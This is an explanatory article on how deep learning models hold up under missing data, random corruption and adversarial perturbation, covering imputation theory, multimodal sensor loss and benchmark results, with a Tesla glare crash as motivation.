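# Robustness of deep models to missing data, random corruption and adversarial attack

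## What does it mean for a deep model to be robust?

Robustness, in deep learning, is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ from its training and test data. A deep learning model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such models sort photographs, read medical scans and help steer cars, and many score well above 90% on test data that resemble their examples. The score can fall sharply when part of an input is missing, when noise or weather degrades it, or when someone alters it to cause a mistake. Researchers have mostly studied these three disturbances separately, with a different measure for each.

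Late one afternoon in November 2023, a Tesla Model Y on an Arizona interstate struck and killed a 71-year-old woman who had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around an earlier crash. The car was using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. The sun was in the eyes of the Tesla's driver, whom police did not charge, CBS News reported in *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death*. Sun glare had also caused the earlier crash, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since examined nine crashes in poor visibility. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert, until just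 before impact.

When glare sends a pixel more light than it can record, the pixel outputs its maximum value, and the picture loses whatever was behind the bright patch. Scattered light also reduces the contrast around the patch. The patch amounts to missing data, and the reduced contrast amounts to corruption. If someone aimed a lamp at the camera to cause an error, the same effects would be an attack.

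### Classifiers, loss and gradients

Most of the evidence on robustness comes from classifiers. A classifier f takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". A 32 × 32 pixel colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, each from 0 to 255, so d is 3,072. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to produce a probability for each label, then predicts the label with the highest probability.

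The training set is a collection of n inputs xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. A loss, ℓ, measures how wrong the model is on a single example. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, which comes to about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training searches for the adjustable numbers, or parameters, θ that make the average loss small:

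minimise over θ:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training uses the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small step against every slope lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. We can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the slopes for the input values instead. Many attacks start from this input gradient, written ∇ₓℓ, which shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to make the model more wrong.

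A model's clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed inputs it gets right in a test set held back from training. It estimates P(f(x) = y), the probability that the model f gives the correct label y for an input x, when the pair (x, y) is drawn from the same distribution D as the training data. With 10,000 test images, the estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point, but it applies only to D. Two classifiers that agree on every image D is likely to produce will get the same score even if they disagree on all other images. Those other images are nearly all the possible ones, since even a small image made of 3,072 eight-bit values can take 256^3,072 different forms.

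Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) distinguishes between a model's error on new data from the training distribution and the further error that arises outside that distribution, and reserves the word "robust" for models that keep both small. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) lists sensor noise, image compression, lighting, weather and gradual drift over time among the ordinary causes of distribution shift, alongside shifts that an attacker induces.

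### Three disturbances in one notation

For missing data, let m be a missingness mask, a list of d zeros and ones with a 1 wherever a value is absent. The model then receives

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ where mᵢ = 0,  and x̃ᵢ = vᵢ where mᵢ = 1,

with vᵢ some stand-in, such as zero, an average or a more careful guess. If masks come from a distribution M, the accuracy to report is E over m ~ M of P(f(x̃) = y), where E denotes an average. Missing data has one feature that the other disturbances lack, which is that the system often has the mask itself. A hospital database records that nobody ordered a blood test, and a model can take that fact as an extra input. The white patch in a dazzled camera is harder, because nothing labels those pixels as absent.

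A corruption is a function c that changes the whole input without regard to the model: it adds noise, blurs the image or lays fog over it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark, draw c from a set C in which each corruption has a weight that approximates its frequency in the real world. Corruption robustness is then the expected accuracy:

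E over c ~ C of P(f(c(x)) = y)

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that someone picks because it makes this particular model fail. A perturbation budget ε caps its size, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the classifier gets credit for an input only if it withstands everything the budget permits:

P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as the minimum, over perturbations δ, of the accuracy on the whole distribution. Read literally, this applies the same δ to every image. The usual convention, stated in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), is stricter because it lets the attacker choose a different δ for each image.

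### How large is a small change?

The size of δ depends on how one measures it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ignoring its sign. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Take a grey picture of only three pixels and change their brightness by a few steps:

| Change δ to the three pixels | L∞ norm | L2 norm | Within an L∞ budget of 4? | Within an L2 budget of 5? |
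|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | yes | yes |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 6.9 | yes | no |
| (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 | no | yes |

An L∞ budget allows a faint change to every pixel at once, and an L2 budget a stronger change to a few. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a stated norm and budget.

The most common budget for colour photographs is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. The fraction comes from rescaling brightness from 0–255 to 0–1. Each colour value may change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a mid-grey of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. In most photographs, a viewer notices either nothing or a slight grain in smooth areas such as sky, and would still name the same object. Budgets vary by data set. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets ε at 0.3, about 76 steps. Anyone can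 see a change of that size, but the digits stay legible.

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may do. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhilin Zhao (2026) cautions that a norm budget is a threat model and not a complete theory of what looks similar to people; its merit is that others can reproduce it. A photograph shifted one pixel to the left looks the same, yet the values along every sharp edge change by far more than 8 steps. A budget can also be too large. With a large enough ε, an attacker can redraw a 3 as an 8, and the label should then change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes the general point that demanding more stability than a task needs can force wrong predictions.

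The threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its parameters, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters, but can either query the model many times and use the outputs to find an effective perturbation, or attack a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. Defences are usually tested against white-box attacks, because protection that depends on secret parameters is lost if they leak.

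### Average case and worst case

Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy over disturbed versions of an input, while adversarial robustness is its accuracy on the worst version. The two can differ greatly. If a photograph has 1,000 possible disturbed versions and a classifier gets one wrong, its average-case score on that photograph is 99.9% and its worst-case score is zero.

Real networks come close to this caricature. Robey and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, at ε = 8/255. It classified 94.38% of the clean images correctly. Accuracy fell to 91.31% when they changed the pixels at random within the budget, and to 1.25% when an attack algorithm chose the changes within the same budget. They also trained a network specifically to withstand nearly all random changes. It lost almost no accuracy under random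 changes, scoring 93.77%, but its accuracy under attack was 0.71%.

Adversarial changes raise the loss more than random ones largely because the attacker matches them to the gradient. For a small δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all d input values, of each value's change times its slope. Random changes mostly cancel in this sum and are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. An attacker gives every change the same sign as its slope, so they all raise the loss. If every slope has size g and every value changes by ε, the attacker raises the loss by about εgd, while random signs typically move it by only about εg√d. With 3,072 input values, the attacker's effect is about 55 times larger, and this ratio grows with the size of the image.

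A classifier that is right for every δ within the budget is also right for a random δ within it, so worst-case accuracy can never exceed average-case accuracy over the same set of changes. The experiments in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 229 trained models, are consistent with this. Training on attacked inputs usually improved accuracy under both attack and random change, but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Training aimed at random change kept clean accuracy high but was less effective against attack. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the set. Thick fog changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a classifier that no attacker could fool at ε = 8/255 might still fail in fog.

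The average is also easier to measure than the worst case. A thousand random draws estimate the average to within about three percentage points. Finding the worst case requires a search, which can't be exhaustive because each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 permitted settings, even counting only whole brightness steps. Testers therefore run an attack and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under that attack. As *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, this is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find failures that a weaker one missed.

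Whether the worst case or the share of bad inputs matters more depends on the use. Xingyu Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, ties the worst case to security, where an attacker will look for the one bad input, and the share of bad inputs to safety, where engineers need to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. He adds that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, not of the model alone. This seems right, but the share of bad inputs is an average, so it depends on how the inputs are weighted. A car that fails only in low sun may have an excellent average over a year of driving and still fail the same commuter every clear evening. Robey and colleagues propose a measure in between, which counts an image as a success only if the answer stays correct under at least a stated share of random changes. When that share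 is 99%, their ordinary network's score falls from 91.31% to 79.17%.

### Stability without accuracy, and two neighbouring problems

A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but useless. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) use this example in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* and conclude that robustness and accuracy are separate properties. They also prove a link between the two. If a classifier has clean accuracy α, and a random disturbance changes the true label for a share s of inputs and the classifier's prediction for a share t, then its accuracy on disturbed inputs is at least α − s − t. For example, with 94% clean accuracy, 1% of true labels changed and 5% of predictions changed, accuracy on disturbed inputs is at least 88%. The robustness measures above avoid the problem of the constant classifier by counting correct predictions,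 not merely unchanged ones.

Poisoning is a different threat, in which the attacker tampers with the training set. Zhao's monograph notes that training a model to resist altered inputs may not help expose a backdoor planted in its data. Inputs from classes the model never learned are another problem. If the model can only choose between "car" and "lorry", neither label is correct for a photograph of a tram, and the best response is to choose neither.

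## How should a model predict when some of its inputs are missing?

Most systems replace missing values with guesses, which is called imputation, and then predict as though the input were complete. How well this works depends on why the values are missing, how flexible the model is, and whether it also receives a mask marking which values were missing.

### Why values go missing

The statistician Donald Rubin defined three mechanisms of missingness in 1976, and reviews such as *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) still start from them. Let X be the complete input, X_obs the part that is present, and M the mask.

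- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data, P(M | X) = P(M). A laboratory that drops one blood tube in a hundred creates such gaps.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** the chance depends only on values that are present, P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs). A hospital might test heart enzymes in most patients over 60 and few younger ones. If it tests without regard to anything but age, and records everyone's age, the missing results are MAR.
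- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything present. A thermometer that cuts out above 40 °C is an example, and so is a ward whose scales cannot weigh the heaviest patients.

Fan calls MCAR a strong and often unrealistic assumption. Telling MAR from MNAR is harder, because the values needed to distinguish them are missing from the table.

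### Prediction is not inference

Rubin's scheme was meant for inference, which estimates facts about a population, such as an average or a correlation. A filling rule that is good for prediction can be bad for inference. In *Predicting missing values*, van Buuren (2026) simulated tables of 1,000 records in which half the values of one variable were missing and the other variables predicted it only weakly. Filling each gap with the best single guess gave a mean squared error of 0.40, against 0.80 for the same guess plus random noise. But best guesses are averages, which vary less than real values, so using them shrank the variable's standard deviation from 1.04 to 0.82. It also raised the variable's correlation with another variable from 0.48 to 0.60. The noisy guesses left both figures unchanged.

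A predictive model has to predict the outcome accurately when values are missing at test time as well as in training, but it does not have to reproduce the spread of the data. An analyst estimating an average can delete incomplete records, but a hospital still needs a prediction for a new patient whose record is incomplete. Statisticians often recommend using the outcome to help fill in missing inputs, which is impossible here because the outcome is not yet known. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines, therefore treated the outcome as missing too during imputation, as it would be in real-time use.

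### The best possible prediction

If we measure mistakes by squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among all cases with the same values present and the same gaps:

f*(x_obs, m) = E[Y | X_obs = x_obs, M = m]

Each mask leaves a different set of inputs available, so each needs its own prediction function. With d inputs there are 2^d possible masks, which is over a million for 20 inputs and over a billion for 30. Training a separate model for each mask works when only a few masks occur, but with more masks, the rare ones have too few examples to learn from.

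Suppose a model must predict y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and their correlation is 0.8. If x₂ is missing completely at random, replacing it with its mean, zero, gives the prediction x₁. The error is x₂, which has variance 1. But among cases with the same x₁, x₂ averages 0.8x₁. Using this conditional mean instead gives the prediction 1.8x₁ and an error of x₂ − 0.8x₁, which has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. No method can achieve a lower error variance from x₁ alone, because the remaining error is independent of x₁.

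Now suppose instead that x₂ is missing whenever it exceeds 1. At x₁ = 0 the conditional mean of x₂ is still 0, but the missing values average about 1.25. Filling in 0 gives a mean squared error of about 1.6 at that point, while predicting 1.25 gives about 0.05. A model can't learn this from the observed values of x₂ in the training data, since none is above 1, but it can learn it from the outcomes, because y averages 1.25 among training cases with x₁ near 0 and x₂ missing. The only extra input it needs is the mask, which shows that x₂ was missing.

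This is why prediction can succeed under MNAR, where the usual methods of inference fail. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of emergency patients who may have a brain injury. A patient with a severe injury often cannot tell staff whether they take blood thinners, so a blank in the medication field is itself evidence of injury. In simulations with up to 70% of one input missing, methods that used the mask came very close to the best achievable error under all five patterns of missingness tested. Standard multiple imputation without the mask did so only in the two MAR scenarios.

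### Why a constant can be good enough

Filling every gap with the same number is crude if the model was trained only on complete data. In *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019) give an example in which an input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome is X² plus noise, and half the inputs are removed at random. A model that has learned X² predicts 0.25 when a missing input is replaced with the mean, 0.5. The correct prediction is 1/3, the average of X², which is larger than the square of the average X.

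Multiple imputation draws many plausible values for the missing input, predicts from each, and averages the predictions. Josse and colleagues prove that this gives the best prediction under MAR, provided the complete-data model is ideal and the draws come from the right distribution. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to fill the gaps in the training data with 0.5 too. A real measurement almost never equals exactly 0.5, so a flexible model can learn to treat 0.5 as missing and output 1/3 there, while still outputting the square of every other input.

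Their main theorem generalises this trick by showing that constant imputation is consistent, meaning that the model's error approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. The proof assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on inputs that are always present, and that the learning method can approximate any function given enough data. The constant itself hardly matters, but it must be the same in training and in use, which rules out filling gaps in the training data with the training average and gaps in the test data with the test average.

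The flexibility condition matters even in the two-input example. If x₂ is missing completely at random half the time and is replaced with zero, the right weight on x₁ is 1 when x₂ is present and 1.8 when it is absent. A linear model must use the same weight on x₁ in both cases, so its mean squared error over all cases is at least about 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best predictor.

*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to every missingness mechanism, including MNAR, to gaps in any number of inputs, and to almost all smooth filling rules. With three inputs, complete cases fill a three-dimensional space. Cases missing one value lie on a surface after filling, because the rule computes the third coordinate from the other two. Cases missing two values lie on a curve. Two such surfaces normally meet only along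 a line, so a point's position nearly always shows which values were missing, and a powerful enough learner can apply the right function on each surface. The exceptions are rules that make these surfaces or curves coincide. With two inputs, for example, a rule that copies x₁ into a missing x₂ and x₂ into a missing x₁ puts both kinds of case on the same diagonal line, and the learner cannot separate them.

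These theorems do not establish how much data the learner will need, and the function it has to learn can contain sudden jumps. In the example of the square, an ideal model outputs about 0.25 for a genuine input of 0.499 but 1/3 for a filled input of 0.5. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that after filling with the conditional mean, no continuous function is optimal on the filled data unless the complete-data function is. Changing the fill value can sometimes remove the jump, as a fill of 0.577, whose square is 1/3, would in this example. But they also give a case in which no continuous filling rule works, so removing the jump from the predictor requires one in the filling rule.

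In practice the jumps may reduce accuracy only slightly. The same paper tested this on simulated data with 50 inputs, half of them missing, and 100,000 training examples. An ordinary neural network, which can represent only continuous functions, came close to the best possible score in every setting when it was given ideal conditional means. Real imputers have to estimate those means, and under MNAR, appending the mask to the imputed data improved predictions markedly.

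### Building the mask into the network

For the two-input example with random gaps, a single formula covers both masks. With m = 1 when x₂ is missing, the best prediction is

x₁ + (1 − m)·x₂ + 0.8·m·x₁

The last term multiplies an input by the mask. A linear model that takes the mask as an extra input cannot produce this term, because the mask can only add a constant to its prediction when x₂ is missing.

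Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020), in *NeuMiss networks*, designed a network around such products. They start with the case where the outcome is linear in the inputs and the inputs are normally distributed. Under MCAR or MAR, filling each gap with its conditional mean then gives the best prediction. With many inputs, the 0.8 becomes a matrix, Σ_mis,obs Σ_obs⁻¹. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the inputs vary together. Σ_obs is the part of it for the inputs that are present, and Σ_mis,obs holds the covariances between the missing inputs and the present ones. Every mask needs the inverse of a different Σ_obs, which brings back the problem of 2^d functions.

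NeuMiss approximates the inverse in steps, using a Neumann series:

S₀ = I,  Sₖ₊₁ = I + (I − Σ_obs)·Sₖ

where I is the identity matrix. For a single number, say 0.5, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 1/0.5 = 2. With suitably scaled inputs, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Each step becomes one layer of the network, and after each layer the network multiplies the result by 1 − m, which sets the entries for missing inputs to zero. One set of weights thus serves every mask, and what the network learns from one pattern of gaps helps with the others. The number of weights grows with d² instead of 2^d: for 20 inputs, a layer has 400 weights, while there are more than a million masks.

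On simulated data with half the values missing, NeuMiss nearly always came second to expectation maximisation, a classical statistical method, when the values were MCAR or MAR. But expectation maximisation became too slow to run at 50 inputs. When the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself, NeuMiss did best, ahead of an ordinary network given the mask and zeros in place of the missing values. The 2021 paper attached an ordinary network to the end of NeuMiss to handle nonlinear relationships and trained the two together. This combination beat every method that imputed first and trained afterwards. All these tests used normally distributed inputs, which NeuMiss was designed for, so they provide little evidence about performance on messier data.

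### How much does better imputation improve predictions?

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction* (ICLR 2025), measured how much better imputation improves predictions on real tables. They took 19 data sets with numerical inputs and removed 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. Values missing in this way are the easiest to impute, so they expected the results to show the most that better imputation can bring. They filled the gaps with four imputers: the plain mean, a linear method, a formula based on the normal distribution, and missForest, which predicts each input from the others with many decision trees. Three models then made the predictions: a basic neural network, a larger network called SAINT, and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines decision trees. Each combination ran with and without the mask on ten random splits of the data. The experiments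 took about a million runs and 325 days of processor time.

They scored both imputation and prediction by R², the share of variation that the guesses account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Raising imputation R² by 0.1 typically raised prediction R² by 0.01 or less, and for XGBoost the gain was about a quarter of that. With 50% of values missing, the best imputer's R² was about 0.3 higher than the worst's, a difference that would raise XGBoost's prediction R² by only 0.0075.

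The mask further reduced the return on better imputation. In a data set on bicycle rentals with half the values missing, the basic network gained 0.23 in prediction for each unit of imputation R² without the mask, and essentially nothing with it. The mask improved predictions even though the gaps were completely random and so held no information about the outcome. Shuffling each record's mask, which kept the number of gaps but not their positions, removed the benefit. Le Morvan and Varoquaux hypothesise that the mask acts as a switch for the jumps described above, which seems plausible. When they made the gaps MNAR, the return on better imputation fell again. Without the mask, it turned negative on average for XGBoost and SAINT, probably because a constant fill is easier to recognise than a realistic one.

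For a flexible model with plenty of data, a simple fill plus the mask is a sound default. XGBoost can also handle missing values directly, by sending those cases at each tree split down whichever side reduces the error most. Better imputation is more likely to be worth the extra computation when the predictor is simple, when the outcome depends roughly linearly on the inputs, or when the model cannot take the mask as an input. Even then, the slowest imputer may not be the best one. The normal-distribution formula was about a hundred times faster than missForest and held up better when half the values were missing. If people will also use the completed table to estimate averages or correlations, van Buuren's results support filling the gaps with noisy draws instead.

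### Images and current methods

These results come from tabular data, and images can behave differently. *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes IICN, a system that trains an imputer and a classifier together. The classifier has one extra label, "imputed", and the imputer learns to fill gaps so that the classifier chooses a real class instead. In the test below, 90% of the images were complete and the rest were missing 50% or 80% of their values at random. SupMIWAE is an earlier method that also trains both parts together.

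| Accuracy on incomplete images | Mean fill | SupMIWAE | IICN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 50% missing | 81.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 80% missing | 73.6% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% missing | 49.1% | 61.1% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% missing | 33.7% | 44.8% | 53.8% |

The gain of 27 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is large, but it doesn't contradict the consistency theorems, because they assume unlimited data and only a tenth of the training images here had gaps. When nine-tenths of the images were incomplete, mean filling's accuracy at 80% missing rose from 33.7% to 51.9%. On five small tables with natural gaps, IICN's advantage over mean filling ranged from about 1 point to 8, and was largest on a table of only 155 patients. Liu and colleagues prove that their method can reach the best possible classifier, but only under MCAR and with some complete training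 examples. The proof also averages over many fills, while the image tests used one. The gaps in those tests were scattered single values, unlike the solid hole that a failed camera or a blocked lens leaves.

Fan's review covers many newer imputers, including large language models and diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The open problems it lists include comparing imputers fairly and extensively, and building pretrained imputers that work across many kinds of data. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) begins to address both. It introduced MissBench, a benchmark of 42 real data sets and 11 missingness patterns, nine of them missing not at random (MNAR). It also describes an imputer based on TabPFN, a network trained once on millions of artificial tables and then applied to new ones.

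### When the meaning of a gap changes

A model that uses the mask is vulnerable to what Catoire and colleagues call missingness shift, a distribution shift in which values go missing for different reasons in use than in training. Suppose a model has learned from the second version of the two-input example, where x₂ is missing only above 1, and a repair then leaves only random gaps. When x₂ is missing at x₁ = 0, the model still predicts 1.25, but the average target is now 0. Its mean squared error there is about 1.9, compared with 0.36 for a model that ignores the mask and fills in x₂ with its conditional mean.

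A successful model can itself cause such a shift. Josse and colleagues point out that a study may lead staff to routinely measure variables they used to measure only sometimes. Catoire and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide before building a model whether it should use the mask, weighing the extra information against the chance that the mask's meaning will change. In their emergency department, if a computer fault blanked the medication field for everyone, a model that relies on the mask would raise its estimate of brain injury even for patients who are awake and talking.

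## What happens when a whole sensor or part of an image is missing?

When a sensor fails, thousands of values disappear together, including those most useful for guessing the others. Self-driving cars often combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and hospitals combine X-rays with blood tests and heart traces. A network that uses several kinds of input, called modalities, can do worse after losing one than a network trained without it.

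### How a network comes to depend on a combination

A multimodal network has to merge, or fuse, its inputs. In early fusion, it joins them near the start, so most layers work on the mixture. In late fusion, each modality has its own network, or encoder, and the system combines only the encoders' outputs. Cross-attention lets parts of one input draw on parts of another. For example, for each word of a caption, the network computes a matching score with every patch of the photograph, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of the patches to the numbers that represent the word.

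An example with two noisy sensors shows how a model comes to depend on having both. Suppose each sensor measures a quantity y, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and adds independent noise of variance 0.5. The best linear prediction of y is 0.4 times the sum of the two readings, with a mean squared error of 0.2. If the second sensor fails and the system substitutes zero, the prediction becomes 0.4 times the first reading and the error rises to 0.44. A model trained on the first sensor alone would multiply its reading by 0.67, for an error of 0.33. The two-sensor model does worse because its weight of 0.4 is optimal only when both readings are available.

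In a deep network, one modality can also dominate training. If text predicts the label well early on, the loss falls, the gradients shrink, and the image encoder may stop improving before it is much use on its own. The imbalance can grow when some modalities are missing from the training data more often than others. *MissBench* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that recognises emotions from language, audio and video. When the three were missing at different rates in training, language consistently produced larger parameter updates than audio or video.

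Some tasks require combining inputs. Hateful Memes, a data set of pictures with captions, includes examples chosen so that neither the picture nor the caption alone is enough to tell whether the meme is hateful.

### Worse than never having had it

*Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of missing inputs. It used ViLT, a transformer (a network of attention layers) that processes words and image patches as one sequence of tokens. The model was trained on complete pairs of images and text, then tested with all the images but only 30% of the text. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50%.

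| Test | Full input | 30% of text left | Model trained on images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb, film genres (F1) | 55.3 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| Food-101, dishes (accuracy) | 91.9 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes (AUROC) | 70.2 | 60.2 | 56.3 |

On the film and food datasets, the multimodal model did worse than the image-only model even though it still had some text. The best layer at which to fuse the inputs depended on the dataset. With 30% of the text available, fusing at the last layer instead of the first raised accuracy on Food-101 to 69.1% but lowered the Hateful Memes score to 57.8.

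Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, found the same weakness in newer designs. They trained nine kinds of network on three tasks, then removed the image from every test case. In all 27 combinations, the average F1 was lower than that of a matching network trained on text alone. Some differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, but others are large. On SNLI-VE, where the model judges whether a photograph supports a sentence, a cross-attention network scored 86.6 with both inputs and 66.4 without the image. Its text-only counterpart scored 81.9.

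Removing the image cut scores by 4.7 points on average. Cross-attention networks had both the largest loss, 20.3 points, and the smallest, 0.1. The smallest was on Hateful Memes, in a version with stronger encoders that had scored no better with images than its text-only counterpart, so there was little benefit to lose. Sui and colleagues also compared the weights of each multimodal network with those of its text-only counterpart. The further the main input directions of the fusion layers had rotated apart, the larger the loss tended to be, with a correlation of 0.91 after adjusting for differences between families of networks. This fits the two-sensor example, in which training on both sensors together changes the weight on each.

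### Lost leads and short gaps in medical signals

A medical recording can lose a whole signal when a lead comes off, or a few seconds when the patient moves. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of loss using six fusion designs and nine data sets from hospitals and wearable sensors. They removed either whole modalities or continuous stretches within each signal, at rates of 20% and 50%. Losing whole modalities reduced AUROC more than losing stretches did on seven of the nine data sets, probably because a short gap still has readings on either side.

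Three of the designs were mixtures of experts, in which a router decides how much each of several subnetworks contributes. As a group, they had the largest average drop in AUROC in 16 of the 18 tests with missing modalities. On sleep recordings with half the signals missing, their AUROC fell by 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.024 for ShaSpec, a design described below. Despite the group's larger drops, one of the three had the highest AUROC on five of the nine data sets at the 50% missing rate. The grouping is loose, since MIRA also uses experts but Zheng and colleagues placed it in another group.

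They also tried imputing missing data in 12-lead ECGs with a diffusion model. Compared with filling in zeros, this raised AUROC by up to 0.038 when the leads had gaps, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole leads were absent. The model imputed each lead separately, so it had no data for an absent lead and could only produce a generic trace. A model that also used the remaining leads might do better.

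MuteBench probably understates the harm from an unexpected failure, because the training data had the same rates of missing inputs as the test data. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to this practice in *MissMAC-Bench* because nobody knows the rates in advance. Their benchmark, for recognising emotion and sentiment, allows no assumptions in training about what will be missing, and tests one trained model on every pattern of missing inputs. MuteBench probably also understates the harm because a "modality" in it is often a single channel, such as one lead of a heart trace. The leads record the same heartbeat from different angles, so the others can partly stand in for a lost one.

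### Driving without lidar or cameras

Cameras and lidar are less interchangeable. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tests detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects in 3D, using nuScenes driving data. Detectors are scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when they find objects in the right places without false alarms. Grace-BEV is the paper's own method.

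| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.8 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| BEVFusion-AD | 68.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| CMT, trained with sensors hidden at random | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| BEVFusion-AD with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |

The first three detectors lost 6 to 13 points without cameras but found almost nothing without lidar. Camera images contain enough information to do better, since DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.3. Many fusion detectors convert each input into an overhead map of the road, then combine the maps. If lidar was always present in training, the later layers come to rely on its precise distances, and an empty lidar map is unlike any input they were trained on.

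*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026), by another group, reports nearly the same collapse for BEVFusion-MIT, a different detector with a similar name, which had an mAP of 1.1 without lidar. *BEVFusion* (2022), which introduced BEVFusion-AD, had presented that detector as robust to missing lidar, but its tests narrowed the lidar's field of view or deleted its readings of some objects, so each scene still contained some lidar data.

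A detection score is only a rough guide to how a car will drive. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) ran tests with the model in control of the vehicle. The system sometimes failed without a large loss of lidar detection, and sometimes kept working despite one.

### Training for the loss

Modality dropout hides inputs at random during training. Zhang and colleagues keep both sensors for half of the training examples, remove all lidar points for a quarter, and black out the camera images for the remaining quarter. They compute the usual loss in each case, so the network has to learn to make useful predictions from either sensor alone. In the two-sensor example, a model that also received the missingness mask could then learn to use 0.4 when both readings were present and 0.67 when one was missing.

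A fairly low dropout rate may be enough. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), trained with a dropout probability of 0.15, kept 67.3% of its mAP without lidar and 85.2% without cameras. But the training has to include the failure in question. When Zhang and colleagues dropped only the cameras in training, their detector scored 5.2 without lidar, compared with 32.8 under the balanced scheme. Dropout can also reduce accuracy when both sensors are working. Adding it to BEVFusion-MIT with no other change lowered the score from 66.9 to 56.1, and the detector scored only 12.1 without lidar.

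Ma and colleagues instead added up separate losses for the tasks a damaged input might leave:

L = λ₁·L_image + λ₂·L_text + λ₃·L_both

The λs set the weight of each task. A mask on the attention scores keeps the image-only answer from using text and the text-only answer from using the image. The method also searches for the best layer at which to fuse image and text. With only 10% of the text left, it raised F1 on film genre classification from 23.1 to 37.3, slightly above the image-only model's 35.0.

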